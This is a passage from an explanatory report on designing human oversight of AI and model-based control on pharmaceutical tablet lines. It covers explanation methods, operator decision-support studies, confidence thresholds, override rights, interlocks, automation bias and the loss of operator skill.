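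|---|---|---|
| Moisture first, then force | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 50 points (30% to 80%) |
| Force first, then moisture | 60 points (20% to 80%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 40 points | 30 points |

The two contributions add up to the 70-point difference between this tablet and the average one. But an operator who saw "dry granules +40, high force +30" on the screen could not tell that neither is very risky alone, and that more than half of the extra risk comes from the combination. The rule about moisture and force would show the combination directly.

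LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the tablet's data, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple equation that gives the closest copies the most weight. For this tablet the equation might be:

predicted risk ≈ 80% − 3 × (change in moisture, in tenths of a percentage point) + 5 × (change in force, in kilonewtons)

An operator could conclude from this that one kilonewton less force lowers the predicted risk to 75%. But the equation holds only near the original tablet. If the usual force is 4 kilonewtons lower, the equation gives a risk of 60%, while the model predicts about 30% for dry granules at the usual force. LIME can also mislead when it explains a decision tree. If every altered copy stays on the same side of the tree's thresholds, the predictions do not change and LIME assigns no importance to either feature.

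### Why a contribution is not a cause

Both methods describe the model's calculation, which may differ from what happened in the die. For example, staff had raised the force on the soft tablets that Mathe and colleagues studied because the powder was poor. Missing measurements cause a related problem. If the blender ran too long on days when the granules were dry, a model without data on blending time would attribute the effect of excess lubricant to moisture. The operator would then try to correct the moisture instead of the blending time.

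The contributions also depend on what the tablet is compared with. If every tablet in the batch came from dry granules, a comparison within that batch would attribute all 50 points to compression force and none to moisture. Both calculations are correct, but this one draws attention to the press and the other to the dryer. Neither shows whether the prediction was right, because SHAP and LIME produce equally precise-looking numbers for a mistaken rejection.

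To find the cause, someone has to check the moisture with a second instrument, inspect the tablet, or change one setting within its approved range while holding the others constant. A screen can help by showing the relevant measurement, its normal range and the time of its last check next to that measurement's contribution to the prediction.

Under clause 8 of the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S, a company testing a model for critical use should record which features contributed to each decision, using methods such as SHAP or LIME where applicable. Staff should review those features before they approve the test results. This review could expose a model that rejects tablets because of the camera that photographed them. The clause does not require SHAP or LIME on the operator's live screen.

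In *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues (2025) propose a dashboard that shows SHAP and LIME explanations and confidence scores where staff accept or override the model's output. The review presents this as a way to support informed decisions, but does not test whether staff make better decisions with it.

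### A suggestion box in a simulated chemical plant

The most detailed evidence about such a screen comes from outside the drug industry. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Participants faced three faults, in scenarios that lasted 15 to 18 minutes:

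- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, so the operator had to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump power in the meantime.
- Temperature control failed in the heat recovery section. Nobody could repair this from the control room, so the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague fixed the equipment on site.

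Both groups had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. One group also had a suggestion box that gave the probable cause, sometimes before any alarm, and a shortened procedure for the current situation. Where the procedure called for a manual setting, one model calculated an exact value. A second model, built from expert knowledge and physical equations, calculated an acceptable range. If the value fell outside the range, the box showed only the range. Participants who agreed with a suggestion pressed a button to acknowledge it before following the steps. The button blinked whenever the advice changed.

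The participants were students, not working operators. The first version of the paper describes them as non-experts with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms. The later journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), describes them as graduate chemical engineering students with intermediate knowledge. On average, they rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5. Both versions report 47 participants in total, but the group sizes they give, 23 without the box and 25 with it, add up to 48.

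| Measure, averaged over the three scenarios | Group with the suggestion box |
|---|---|
| Recovery of the plant and severity of the consequences | About the same |
| Time to act and to recover | Shorter |
| Agreement with the written procedure | Closer |
| Number of alarms and of process displays opened | Lower |
| Workload ratings | Lower |
| Situation awareness scores | Lower |
| Overall performance | Worse in the first version's results, better in the journal version |

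The suggestion box therefore made participants faster without clearly changing how the incidents ended. The contradiction over overall performance is hard to resolve. The researchers based that measure on recovery time, which supports the journal version, but the first version reports better performance for one group in its results and for the other in its discussion. The researchers also compared averages without testing whether each difference between the groups could be due to chance.

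Situation awareness means how well a person understands what the plant is doing and what will happen next. Both versions conclude that the box increased it, although they report lower scores with the box. One of the two scores is hard to interpret. The standard questionnaire adds understanding and spare attention and subtracts the demands of the situation. Both versions give the formula as demand minus attention, so a lower score could mean better awareness.

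The other awareness score, from questions asked during the scenarios, is more worrying. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), a companion paper on the same comparison, found that the group with the box scored significantly lower on these questions. It warns that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system. It also reports a lower workload, but its detailed results show a significant reduction only in frustration, not in the overall workload rating.

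Eye tracking suggests one reason. During critical alarms, participants with the box looked more at the suggestion and the control they had to adjust than at the procedure. They may have known what to do next without knowing why, which could lead operators to follow a wrong suggestion (automation bias). The experiment could not test this because the researchers treated the suggested values as optimal. Its results therefore apply only when the advice is good, and a model on a tablet line will sometimes give bad advice.

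### What happens in an alarm flood

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. If each alarm takes 40 seconds to read and check, an operator can handle 15 in ten minutes. If 30 arrive in that time, half will still be waiting, and the most important one may be among them.

Many of these alarms can share one cause. On a tablet press, powder that stops flowing freely leaves the dies underfilled, which can set off alarms for low force, low weight, low hardness and a high reject rate. A suggestion box can make these alarms easier to handle by grouping them under "check powder flow from the hopper". It can also overload operators further by adding another message to read, especially if the advice keeps changing and the button keeps blinking.

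The third formaldehyde scenario was an alarm flood. In the journal version, Abbas and colleagues report that the group with the box followed the procedure less accurately and felt a higher workload in this scenario than in a simpler one. They suggest either full automation or manual handling when people can no longer follow the recommendations precisely.

A later analysis, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), separates the effects of the suggestion box from those of other changes to the control room. It uses data from 87 of the 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who took part in the wider experiment. Participants worked in four groups. The first had paper procedures and ordinary alarms. The second had prioritised alarms, which filter out less critical ones. The third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the suggestion box as well.

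In the two simpler scenarios, participants with the box reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone and triggered fewer alarms. In the second scenario, the consequences were also less severe. In the flood, the only statistically significant difference was that participants with the box acknowledged more alarms. It is unclear whether this is an improvement, because Amazu and colleagues say that acknowledging many alarms can mean the operator has failed to recognise the critical one.

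They also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of keeping the reactor safe during the flood.

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, suggestion box | 31% | 45% |

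The paper emphasises the first model, in which prioritised alarms with paper procedures did best. The second model ranks the suggestion box highest. Direct comparisons of failure rates do not firmly support either ranking, because neither the box nor the change from paper to screen made a significant difference. Prioritising alarms reduced failures significantly, but this was one of almost 100 tests in the paper, of which about five would look significant by chance alone. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, a companion paper by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, reports that the group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures also rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups rated theirs.

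The number of alarms was among the strongest predictors of failure in both models, but reaction time did not predict it in either. The suggestion box's clearest benefit was a faster reaction. A company with a tablet line should therefore judge such a box by whether the operator resolves the fault, not by how soon the operator touches a control.

### When to interrupt the operator

A tablet press has an advantage over the simulated reactor because an overwhelmed operator can usually stop it. The operator also stands near the machine and can look at the tablets. Even so, the experiment suggests reducing the number of alarms before adding advice about them. During an alarm flood, the advice box could show only the most urgent action and change the message only when that action changes.

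How urgently the system should interrupt the operator depends on the time left before a limit is reached. Suppose hardness is 110 newtons and the lower limit is 90. If hardness is falling by 1 newton every ten minutes, the operator has 200 minutes, so a mark on the trend chart is enough. If it is falling by 1 newton a minute, only 20 minutes remain and a sound is justified. A prediction that requires no action can stay on a page that the operator opens when convenient.

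Abbas and colleagues also propose timing help according to the operator's behaviour. They trained a model on plant data, alarms and participants' actions, and report that it predicted failure in the flood scenario with 95.8% accuracy. However, they identified the model's "failure" state by comparing its output with the participants who had failed, so this figure does not measure how well the model would work for a new operator. A false warning during a flood would also add to the operator's load, which the model is meant to reduce.

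### Confidence thresholds and the "undecided" output

Some interruptions occur because the model's prediction is uncertain. Under Clause 9 of the draft Annex 22, companies should log the model's confidence score for each prediction during testing, where applicable. They should also set a threshold so that the model gives an answer only when this is suitable. If confidence is very low, they should consider having the model return "undecided" instead. The draft does not require this output, although Digital Journal describes it as mandatory for every model.

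The threshold determines how much work people have to do. In an invented example, a model classifies 1,000 tablet samples as good or bad and gets 50 wrong. Most of its errors have low confidence scores. A person needs two minutes to check each undecided sample.

| Minimum confidence for an automatic answer | Samples sent to a person | Errors left among the automatic answers | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
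| None | 0 | 50 | None |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 90% | 150 | 16 | 5 hours |
| 95% | 300 | 7 | 10 hours |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% sends 100 more samples to a person and removes 14 errors from the automatic answers. Raising it to 95% sends another 150 samples but removes only 9 more errors. If the samples arrive during one eight-hour shift, one person could not check all those sent at 95%, and by rushing might miss errors they would have found with fewer samples to check. The company therefore has to consider how many staff are available when it sets the threshold.

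A threshold is useful only if the confidence scores are accurate, meaning that roughly nine in ten predictions with a score of about 90% are right. A company can check this with thousands of tablets, but 29 batches are too few for a reliable check. Even accurate scores can become misleading when the material changes, because a model may assign high scores to predictions about powder from a supplier that was not in its training data. Hamaguchi and colleagues calculated the distance from the training data, and a large distance could be a second reason to return "undecided".

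The screen also has to show that "undecided" is neither a pass nor a rejection. The operator needs to know who will decide, by when, and where the tablets are in the meantime. EMA asked the experts at its 2026 workshop what mechanisms companies need for timely escalation when a model's automatic safeguards fail or detect uncertainty.

### Do reasons improve decisions or only acceptance?

Reviews of control-room research often treat explanations as helpful. Mancuso and colleagues (2025) call explainability essential for situation awareness and effective decisions, and link clear reasoning to greater trust. But their summary relies partly on the formaldehyde project, which did not test explanations separately. Participants with the suggestion box received the probable cause, the steps and the recommended value together, so it is unclear which of these made them faster.

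The project's evidence about explanations is correlational. Participants who found the advice easier to understand had higher awareness scores, and those who trusted it more reacted faster. The explanation may have helped them, or participants who already understood the plant may have found the advice clearer. One participant relied on the procedures instead of the box, failed, and still gave the AI a higher trust rating than the comparison participant did. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as a belief that following the advice would have worked better, in which case the rating reflects hindsight more than the quality of any decision.

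An earlier experiment gives better evidence for decision support in general. According to Abbas and colleagues, Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students a system for identifying the right procedure during abnormal events in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%. Again, the experiment tested whether people benefit from advice but did not isolate the effect of the reasons behind it.

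The difference between acceptance and better decisions matters because most recommendations from a good model are right. In a hypothetical set of 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, adding reasons makes operators more willing to accept both kinds.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
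| Correct decisions in total | 77 | 88 |
| Loss at €10,000 per wrong recommendation accepted and €500 per right one rejected | €59,000 | €82,000 |

Operators make more correct decisions when they see the reasons for a recommendation, and would probably report more trust, yet the company loses more money. Neither a survey of trust nor the total number of correct decisions would reveal this loss, so the company has to count correct decisions separately for right and wrong recommendations.

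Reasons are most likely to help operators catch wrong recommendations when they point to something the operator can check outside the model. "Moisture +40" gives the operator little to check. An operator who sees "Recommended because moisture reads 1.2%, the lowest in 40 batches; last manual check six hours ago" can take a fresh sample before accepting. If the sample shows normal moisture, the operator has found both a faulty sensor and a wrong recommendation.

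## Designing overrides, limits and safe fallback

An operator who finds from a fresh sample that a recommendation is wrong can override it by rejecting it or replacing it with another setting. But a fast press can make thousands of tablets at the wrong setting before the sample result arrives, so the line also needs limits and automatic safeguards that work when nobody has noticed a problem.

### Limits on what the model may set

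A hard limit is the highest or lowest value that the press accepts for a setting, and a rate limit is the furthest the setting may move in a given time. MPC accounts for these limits when planning, but a software fault or a mistyped value can defeat limits that exist only inside the controller, so a second set outside it is safer. In the design by Luo and colleagues, an industrial computer calculates the settings and sends them to the press's programmable logic controller (PLC), a simpler computer that operates the machinery. Engineers can program the PLC to reject any value outside the approved limits.

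A hard limit based on past settings may be too wide to protect the tablets. In the records that Luo and colleagues used, the fill setting ranged from 5.20 to 6.95 millimetres, with a median of 5.92. If 5.92 millimetres gives an 800-milligram tablet and weight is proportional to the setting, the extremes give tablets of about 703 and 939 milligrams. The company's range for superior tablets allows only 16 milligrams either way, or about 0.12 millimetres of fill. The line may need the wide range because powder density changes between batches, but within a batch, a narrower limit around the setting that gave the right weight at the start protects the tablets better.

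A rate limit slows a controller's justified corrections as well as its errors. With a limit of 0.02 millimetres per minute, a faulty controller needs almost six minutes to push the weight out of the superior range, which leaves time for two or three samples. Under the same limit, if the granules suddenly become 4% denser, the tablets are 32 milligrams too heavy, and the press makes about 17,000 overweight tablets before the controller brings the weight back into range.

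Approved limits also reduce the number of decisions the quality unit has to make. According to FDA's draft *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025), minor adjustments typically do not need additional approval if they stay within scientifically justified limits that the quality unit approved in advance, and if the unit reviews the production data before it accepts or rejects the batch. This supports the narrower reading of the Purolea letter, in which the quality unit approves the controller and its limits instead of each movement of a punch. However, the draft predates the letter and covers process control in general.

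### Interlocks that work without the model

An interlock stops or blocks an action whenever a fixed condition occurs. For example, it can stop the press when the compression force exceeds a safe maximum. An interlock needs a different sensor from the controller's to protect against a faulty measurement, because if both use the same scale and that scale is wrong, the interlock will not react.

*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident of this kind at a Chinese plant that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. A model predictive controller was changing the plant's output while one of its main measurements read about 2.6% too low. The controller acted on the false reading, and the operators on duty did not understand its unusual moves. They switched the controller off only when the argon content at another point in the plant fell below 97% and set off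 an alarm, which worked because it did not rely on the faulty reading.

FDA's draft applies similar reasoning to models. A model that assumes a blender mixes evenly cannot detect powder that has begun to clump on the walls. FDA therefore considers current process models insufficient on their own and expects companies to combine them with testing or monitoring. *Advanced manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that US industry groups replied that models alone are enough to assess whether a batch is uniform, and that ruling this out could impede new manufacturing methods. The second argument may be true, but companies would still need a way to detect the clumping.

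The PLC also needs a rule for when the model's computer stops responding. It can hold the last setting for a few seconds, then switch to the press's ordinary weight control and alert the operator.

### Approval, veto and the time budget

Requiring the operator's approval before a change suits slow decisions, such as when to stop adding liquid to the granules. A veto lets the change go ahead unless the operator objects. A recommendation awaiting approval should expire, because a fill depth that was right at 10:00 may be wrong by 10:10.

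On a fast press, the choice depends on how many tablets the press makes before anyone can respond:

tablets affected = press speed × (time to detect the fault + time to respond)

The press that Luo and colleagues studied makes about 180,000 tablets an hour, or 50 a second, and an automatic tester samples them every two minutes. If a fault begins just after one sample, the press makes 6,000 tablets before the next. If an operator then needs three minutes to read the result, decide and act, the press makes another 9,000, for a total of 15,000 tablets, or 12 kilograms.

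| Event | Delay | Tablets made in that time |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic gate responds to a force reading | 1 second (assumed) | 50 |
| A veto period ends | 30 seconds (assumed) | 1,500 |
| The next weight sample arrives | 2 minutes | 6,000 |
| The operator responds to that sample | 5 minutes | 15,000 |

The three minutes are an assumption, so a company should time its own operators. Yang and colleagues timed two operators in a training exercise in which a simulated controller made wrong decisions and the operators had to switch to manual control. Operators who know they are in an exercise may respond faster than they would on an ordinary shift.

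A veto is a formality if the veto period is too short for the operator to get an independent measurement and respond to it. During a 30-second veto period on this press, the operator will usually have no new weight result and can object only based on what they already know. Extending the period to five minutes allows a check, but the press then makes 15,000 tablets at the old setting, which may be wrong. The company can slow the press, measure more often or have the machine divert doubtful tablets automatically.

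The two-minute samples also miss some faults. If one of the 65 punches is faulty, it makes about 92 of every 6,000 tablets. A sample of 20 includes one of its tablets less than a third of the time, and even when it does, averaging the sample hides most of the error. To catch this fault quickly, the press has to measure the compression force on every tablet and reject any tablet whose force is outside the limits.

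### Taking over without a jump

Diversion keeps doubtful tablets separate from the rest while the operator decides whether to take over. When the operator switches to manual control, the press should keep its current setting until the operator changes it. Otherwise it might jump to a value that someone typed into the manual field hours earlier.

The return to automatic control can cause a jump too. Suppose a PID controller had lowered the fill depth by 0.10 millimetres before the operator took over and lowered it by another 0.20. If the controller resumes with its old integral sum, it may immediately raise the fill depth by 0.20 millimetres, which adds about 27 milligrams to an 800-milligram tablet. Engineers prevent this by resetting the sum, *S*, at the moment of transfer:

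S = [u(manual) − Kp × e − Kd × Δe] / Ki

Here *u(manual)* is the operator's total change from the original setting, *e* is the latest error and *Δe* is the change in the error since the previous measurement. The controller's first output then equals the operator's setting. An MPC system can do the same if it starts its plan from the actual setting and keeps updating its predictions while the operator is in control.

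If a faulty scale has led the controller to set the wrong fill depth, a smooth transfer to manual control leaves the operator starting from that depth. It is then safer to divert the tablets first, weigh some on a second scale, and move back towards a setting that worked earlier in the same batch. A setting from another batch may be wrong for the current powder.

### Diverting tablets and tracing them

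Diverted tablets go into a separate container until someone decides what to do with them, whereas rejected tablets are waste. The gate should move to the divert position if it loses power, and a sensor should confirm the move.

FDA's *Q13 Continuous Manufacturing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2023), the US edition of an international guideline, gives an example of when to divert material. A feeder on a continuous tablet line briefly delivers 20% too much drug, and the blender evens out part of the surge. If the surge lasts less than 90 seconds, the blend stays between 90% and 110% of the intended drug content, so the company accepts surges of up to 80 seconds. It keeps the tablets after a 40-second surge, but after a 300-second surge the automation system diverts the affected material and resumes collection when all of it has passed. Several 40-second surges close together can also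 spoil the blend, although each is acceptable alone. The company therefore needs to monitor the blend itself and may also limit how often surges can occur.

The number of tablets the company must set aside depends on how precisely it can trace them. Suppose a sample at 10:00 is good, the next one at 10:02 is bad, and the operator diverts the stream at 10:05. The fault could have begun at any time after 10:00, so 15,000 tablets are suspect. A safety margin of one minute on each side raises this to 21,000.

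If the press fills a new container every ten minutes and changed containers at 10:00, the suspect tablets are in two containers that together hold 60,000 tablets. If all the tablets have gone into one drum, the whole drum is suspect. In the guideline's tablet example, the company gives each segment of the batch a unique code, but a code in a database helps only if staff can still physically separate that segment from the rest.

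### Who may override, and what to record

Operators should be able to add protection immediately, but need permission to remove it. The table shows one way to apply this principle.

| Action | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Reject a recommendation, divert tablets or stop the press | The operator, at any time |
| Change a setting within the approved limits | The operator |
| Return control to the model after a fault | The operator, after the checks in the written procedure |
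| Return diverted tablets to the batch | The quality unit |
| Widen a limit, disable an interlock or change the model | The quality unit, through change control |

Romero-Obon and colleagues also recommend tying access to each person's role and logging every override, but they report no results from a factory that did this. Under the draft Annex 22, companies should keep records of human review. Bhandari notes in Pharmaceutical Online that this review may involve checking or testing every output, depending on how critical the use is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model.

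The computer can automatically record the time of an override, the operator's identity, the model version, the measurements on the screen, the recommended value, and the setting before and after. It can also record where the tablets went and when automatic control resumed. The operator then needs to add only the reason.

Awkward paperwork discourages justified overrides. If an operator can accept a recommendation with one click but must complete a five-minute form to reject it, the press makes 15,000 tablets before the operator can override it. The operator should be able to act first and choose a reason from a short list afterwards. An override within the approved limits should not automatically start a deviation investigation, or operators will learn to avoid overrides.

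Production targets have a similar effect, because diverted tablets reduce the shift's output. BlueSky Thinking reports a study in which workers who ignored an AI's advice received smaller bonuses even when they made better decisions. Pressure can also cause bad overrides. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of field data from a large retailer, reports that managers' changes could harm performance when they came from stakeholder pressure or misaligned incentives. On a tablet line, an operator who is behind schedule might reject advice to slow the press. A company can reduce both problems by not counting output lost to justified diversions and slowdowns against the operator's target.

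### When the override itself fails

An operator may be wrong about which mode is active. "Manual" on the model's screen may mean only that the model's computer has stopped sending settings, while the tablet press's own weight control is still running. If the operator then lowers the fill depth, the weight control gradually raises it again. The screen should show who or what controls each setting.

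An operator who takes over only one setting can cause unexpected effects. If a predictive controller can no longer move the fill depth, it recalculates using the remaining settings, so it may change the punch gap when the operator expects nothing else to move. In another training exercise, Yang and colleagues let a novice control one valve while the algorithm controlled the other settings. The flow through the novice's valve did not rise in step with the other flows, and the argon measurement fluctuated.

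A controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator may take over a press whose fill depth is already close to its limit. When the operator takes over, the screen should show how far each setting has moved since the start of the batch.

The fallback may also fail because nobody has practised it. At the air-separation plant, the accident continued after the controller was switched off. The operators' manual control was so slow that the argon content fell below 92%, the level at which the plant has to stop production. The accident lasted six hours and disrupted a steelworks that used the oxygen. Yang and colleagues also cite an analysis of human errors in accidents, in which 40% were failures to act, 31% were delays and 24% were actions that made the situation worse. Making the override button easier to reach would help with failures to act and delays, but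 not with actions that make the situation worse.

A fallback can fail because operators have lost manual skill, because the press's ordinary weight control still has the gains for a previous product, or because the backup recipe is out of date. A company can test the fallback during start-up, when it discards the tablets anyway, by disconnecting the model's computer and measuring how long the press takes to return to the target weight.

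### Whether people's overrides improve decisions

The strongest factory evidence comes from electronics. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran an experiment with one shift of workers at a Siemens factory. Each worker judged 200 pictures of products as faultless or defective, for 9,600 judgements in total. All of them saw a quality score from an AI model, and some, selected at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the model had located a possible defect.

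| Measure | AI alone | Workers with the score | Workers with the score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for good and defective products) | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective products found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct predictions overruled | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Workers who saw only the score caught most of the AI's mistakes but still did worse than the AI alone, because they also overrode some of its correct predictions, which greatly outnumber the wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, these workers would correct about 43 of them but override 62 correct ones. Workers with heatmaps would correct 48 and override 13 correct ones.

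The heatmap gave workers a specific place to check in the picture, and they took no longer to decide. This experiment is better evidence for showing reasons than the formaldehyde experiments, because the heatmap was the only difference between the groups. But the benefit may not carry over to every task. In a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists, heatmaps reduced the share of correct predictions that participants overruled from 27.6% to 17.9%, but also reduced the share of wrong predictions they overruled from 57.7% to 50.8%. Overall accuracy still improved. Both tasks had only two possible answers, so overruling a wrong prediction always gave the right one, whereas an operator who rejects a wrong fill depth still has to find a better one.

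Evidence from process plants mostly shows how often people switch a controller off, not whether they were right to. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older report, cites average running times of 86% in a Shell survey of advanced controllers and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* gives two reasons why such controllers perform badly or operators turn them off: wrong or missing models, and too little training in how the controller works. Running time does not distinguish the first case, where the operator may be right to switch off, from the second, where the controller may be working properly.

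George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a field experiment in which a car-parts retailer let merchants override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The article attributes the useful overrides to private information that the tool lacked. The retail data in *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* also supported overrides when historical data were scarce or conditions were uncertain. The closest equivalent to these conditions on a tablet line is probably powder from a new supplier, but none of these studies took place in a drug factory.

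Understanding a model can also make people too confident when they correct it. MIT Sloan describes an experiment at a fashion company in which staff overruled a model they could understand more often than one they couldn't, because they examined its reasoning and believed they had found a fault. The Siemens workers could compare a heatmap with the product in the picture, but the fashion staff may have had no similarly immediate way to check their explanations.

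The recorded reason can help a company tell whether an operator overrode the model because it lacked information or because the operator distrusted it. If the reason is "The feeder has just come back from cleaning," the model may not have had that information. The operator can act on it at once within the approved limits, and engineers can consider adding it to the model's data. If the reason is "This setting looks too low," the operator can test that doubt by taking a measurement while the press diverts the tablets. Such doubts are worth checking even when the operator cannot explain them. At the air-separation plant, the controller's unusual moves were an early sign of the faulty measurement, and checking the instrument then could have prevented much of the accident.

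## Whether operators stay effective and how to keep them so

The operators at the air-separation plant could switch to manual control, but they worked too slowly to keep the argon content from falling. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described this kind of problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Drawing on process control, she argued that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable operator still leaves that operator the tasks that are too hard to automate. Automation also removes the routine work through which people learn to do those tasks.

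Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the process settles quickly, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched a controller for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

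A crew can easily go a year without practicing a manual takeover. Suppose a tablet press needs six takeovers a year, at random times, and four crews share the shifts equally. Each crew has an 18% chance of handling none of them that year. If a better controller halves the number of takeovers, the chance rises to 42%. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training because operators so rarely have to step in.

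*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies rather than its own experiment. It also raises the concern that people without manual experience would replace the former manual operators then supervising the first automated plants. Thomas Carganico, a consultant, similarly told R&D World that the experts at life-science companies who can check an AI model's output often have decades of experience from before AI, and that beginners may struggle to gain such experience if machines do the entry-level work.

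An operator may stop watching closely, trust the automation too much, lose track of what the process is doing, or lose the skill to control it. These problems can occur together, but a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Falling vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a plain clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed jumps more often after the first half-hour. Bainbridge cited this research to support the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

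Mackworth's watchers still reported most of the jumps, so it is too strong to say that people cannot do this kind of monitoring. But the jumps came minutes apart, while serious faults on a tablet press may be weeks apart. Bainbridge concluded that automatic audible alarms have to do the monitoring, but that leaves open who would notice if the alarm system failed.

One traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them write readings in a log. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An hourly entry in a batch record therefore shows that an operator visited the screen, but not that they would have recognised a problem.

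### Automation bias

Operators can also miss faults when they are busy. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Shorter monitoring periods would not solve this problem.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) examined how people use an automated aid when running a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The 24 participants were engineering students, one of whom the researchers excluded for not following instructions. They first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. Before they used the aid, the researchers also told them that it could fail and that they should check it.

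For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many they had detected themselves. The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| Failure of the aid during the test | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had experienced missed faults |
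|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Second missed fault | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

The warning alone did little, but a single real failure had a large effect on the group that had only been warned. However, students who had learned not to rely on the alarms still trusted the diagnoses. Conversely, in an earlier experiment at the same institute, wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely while the aid reported no fault.

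Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had previously checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading needed to disprove it. Requiring an operator to open a trend chart before accepting a recommendation may therefore increase checking without ensuring that the operator takes in what the chart shows.

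The groups were small and each student faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the percentages are imprecise. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the share who followed a wrong diagnosis in similar experiments ranged from 21% to 75%.

Automation bias affects professionals too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong advice about mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The review of complacency states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Bahner and colleagues' results are compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the better-trained group overlooked 18% of the missed faults. The review also states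 that the bias affects teams, so a second person's signature is not full protection.

The type of advice matters too. Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots whose aircraft were icing up. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended an action. This is another reason to list possible causes of soft tablets instead of recommending one force, at least when there is time to investigate.

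### Losing track of the process

An operator in manual control remembers recent changes, expects certain effects from them and has plans for the next few minutes. Bainbridge noted that this knowledge takes time to build, and that manual operators may come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who takes over from a controller after an alarm has had no such preparation. The fast press that Luo and colleagues studied would make 45,000 tablets during 15 minutes of preparation.

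Manzey and colleagues compared levels of automation with 56 engineering students on a revised version of the spacecraft simulation. One group worked manually. The second received a diagnosis from the aid, and the third received a diagnosis and a list of actions to carry out. For the fourth, the aid carried out every action once the student confirmed its plan.

The three aids improved performance and reduced workload, but students with the most automated aid had problems when they had to return to manual control. These problems could reflect poor awareness, lack of practice or both. Automation bias occurred with all three aids. Carrying out the actions themselves may thus keep people better prepared to take over, but it does not make them more critical of the advice.

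However, in an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), which Manzey and colleagues also describe, people controlled the system better after the aid failed completely if it had previously acted on its own unless they vetoed it. People with this kind of aid had spent more of their time checking its diagnoses. Differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that automation can improve awareness if operators use the time it saves to examine the process. In the formaldehyde experiment, the group with the suggestion box instead scored lower on questions about the state of the plant.

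### Skill decay and the colonoscopy studies

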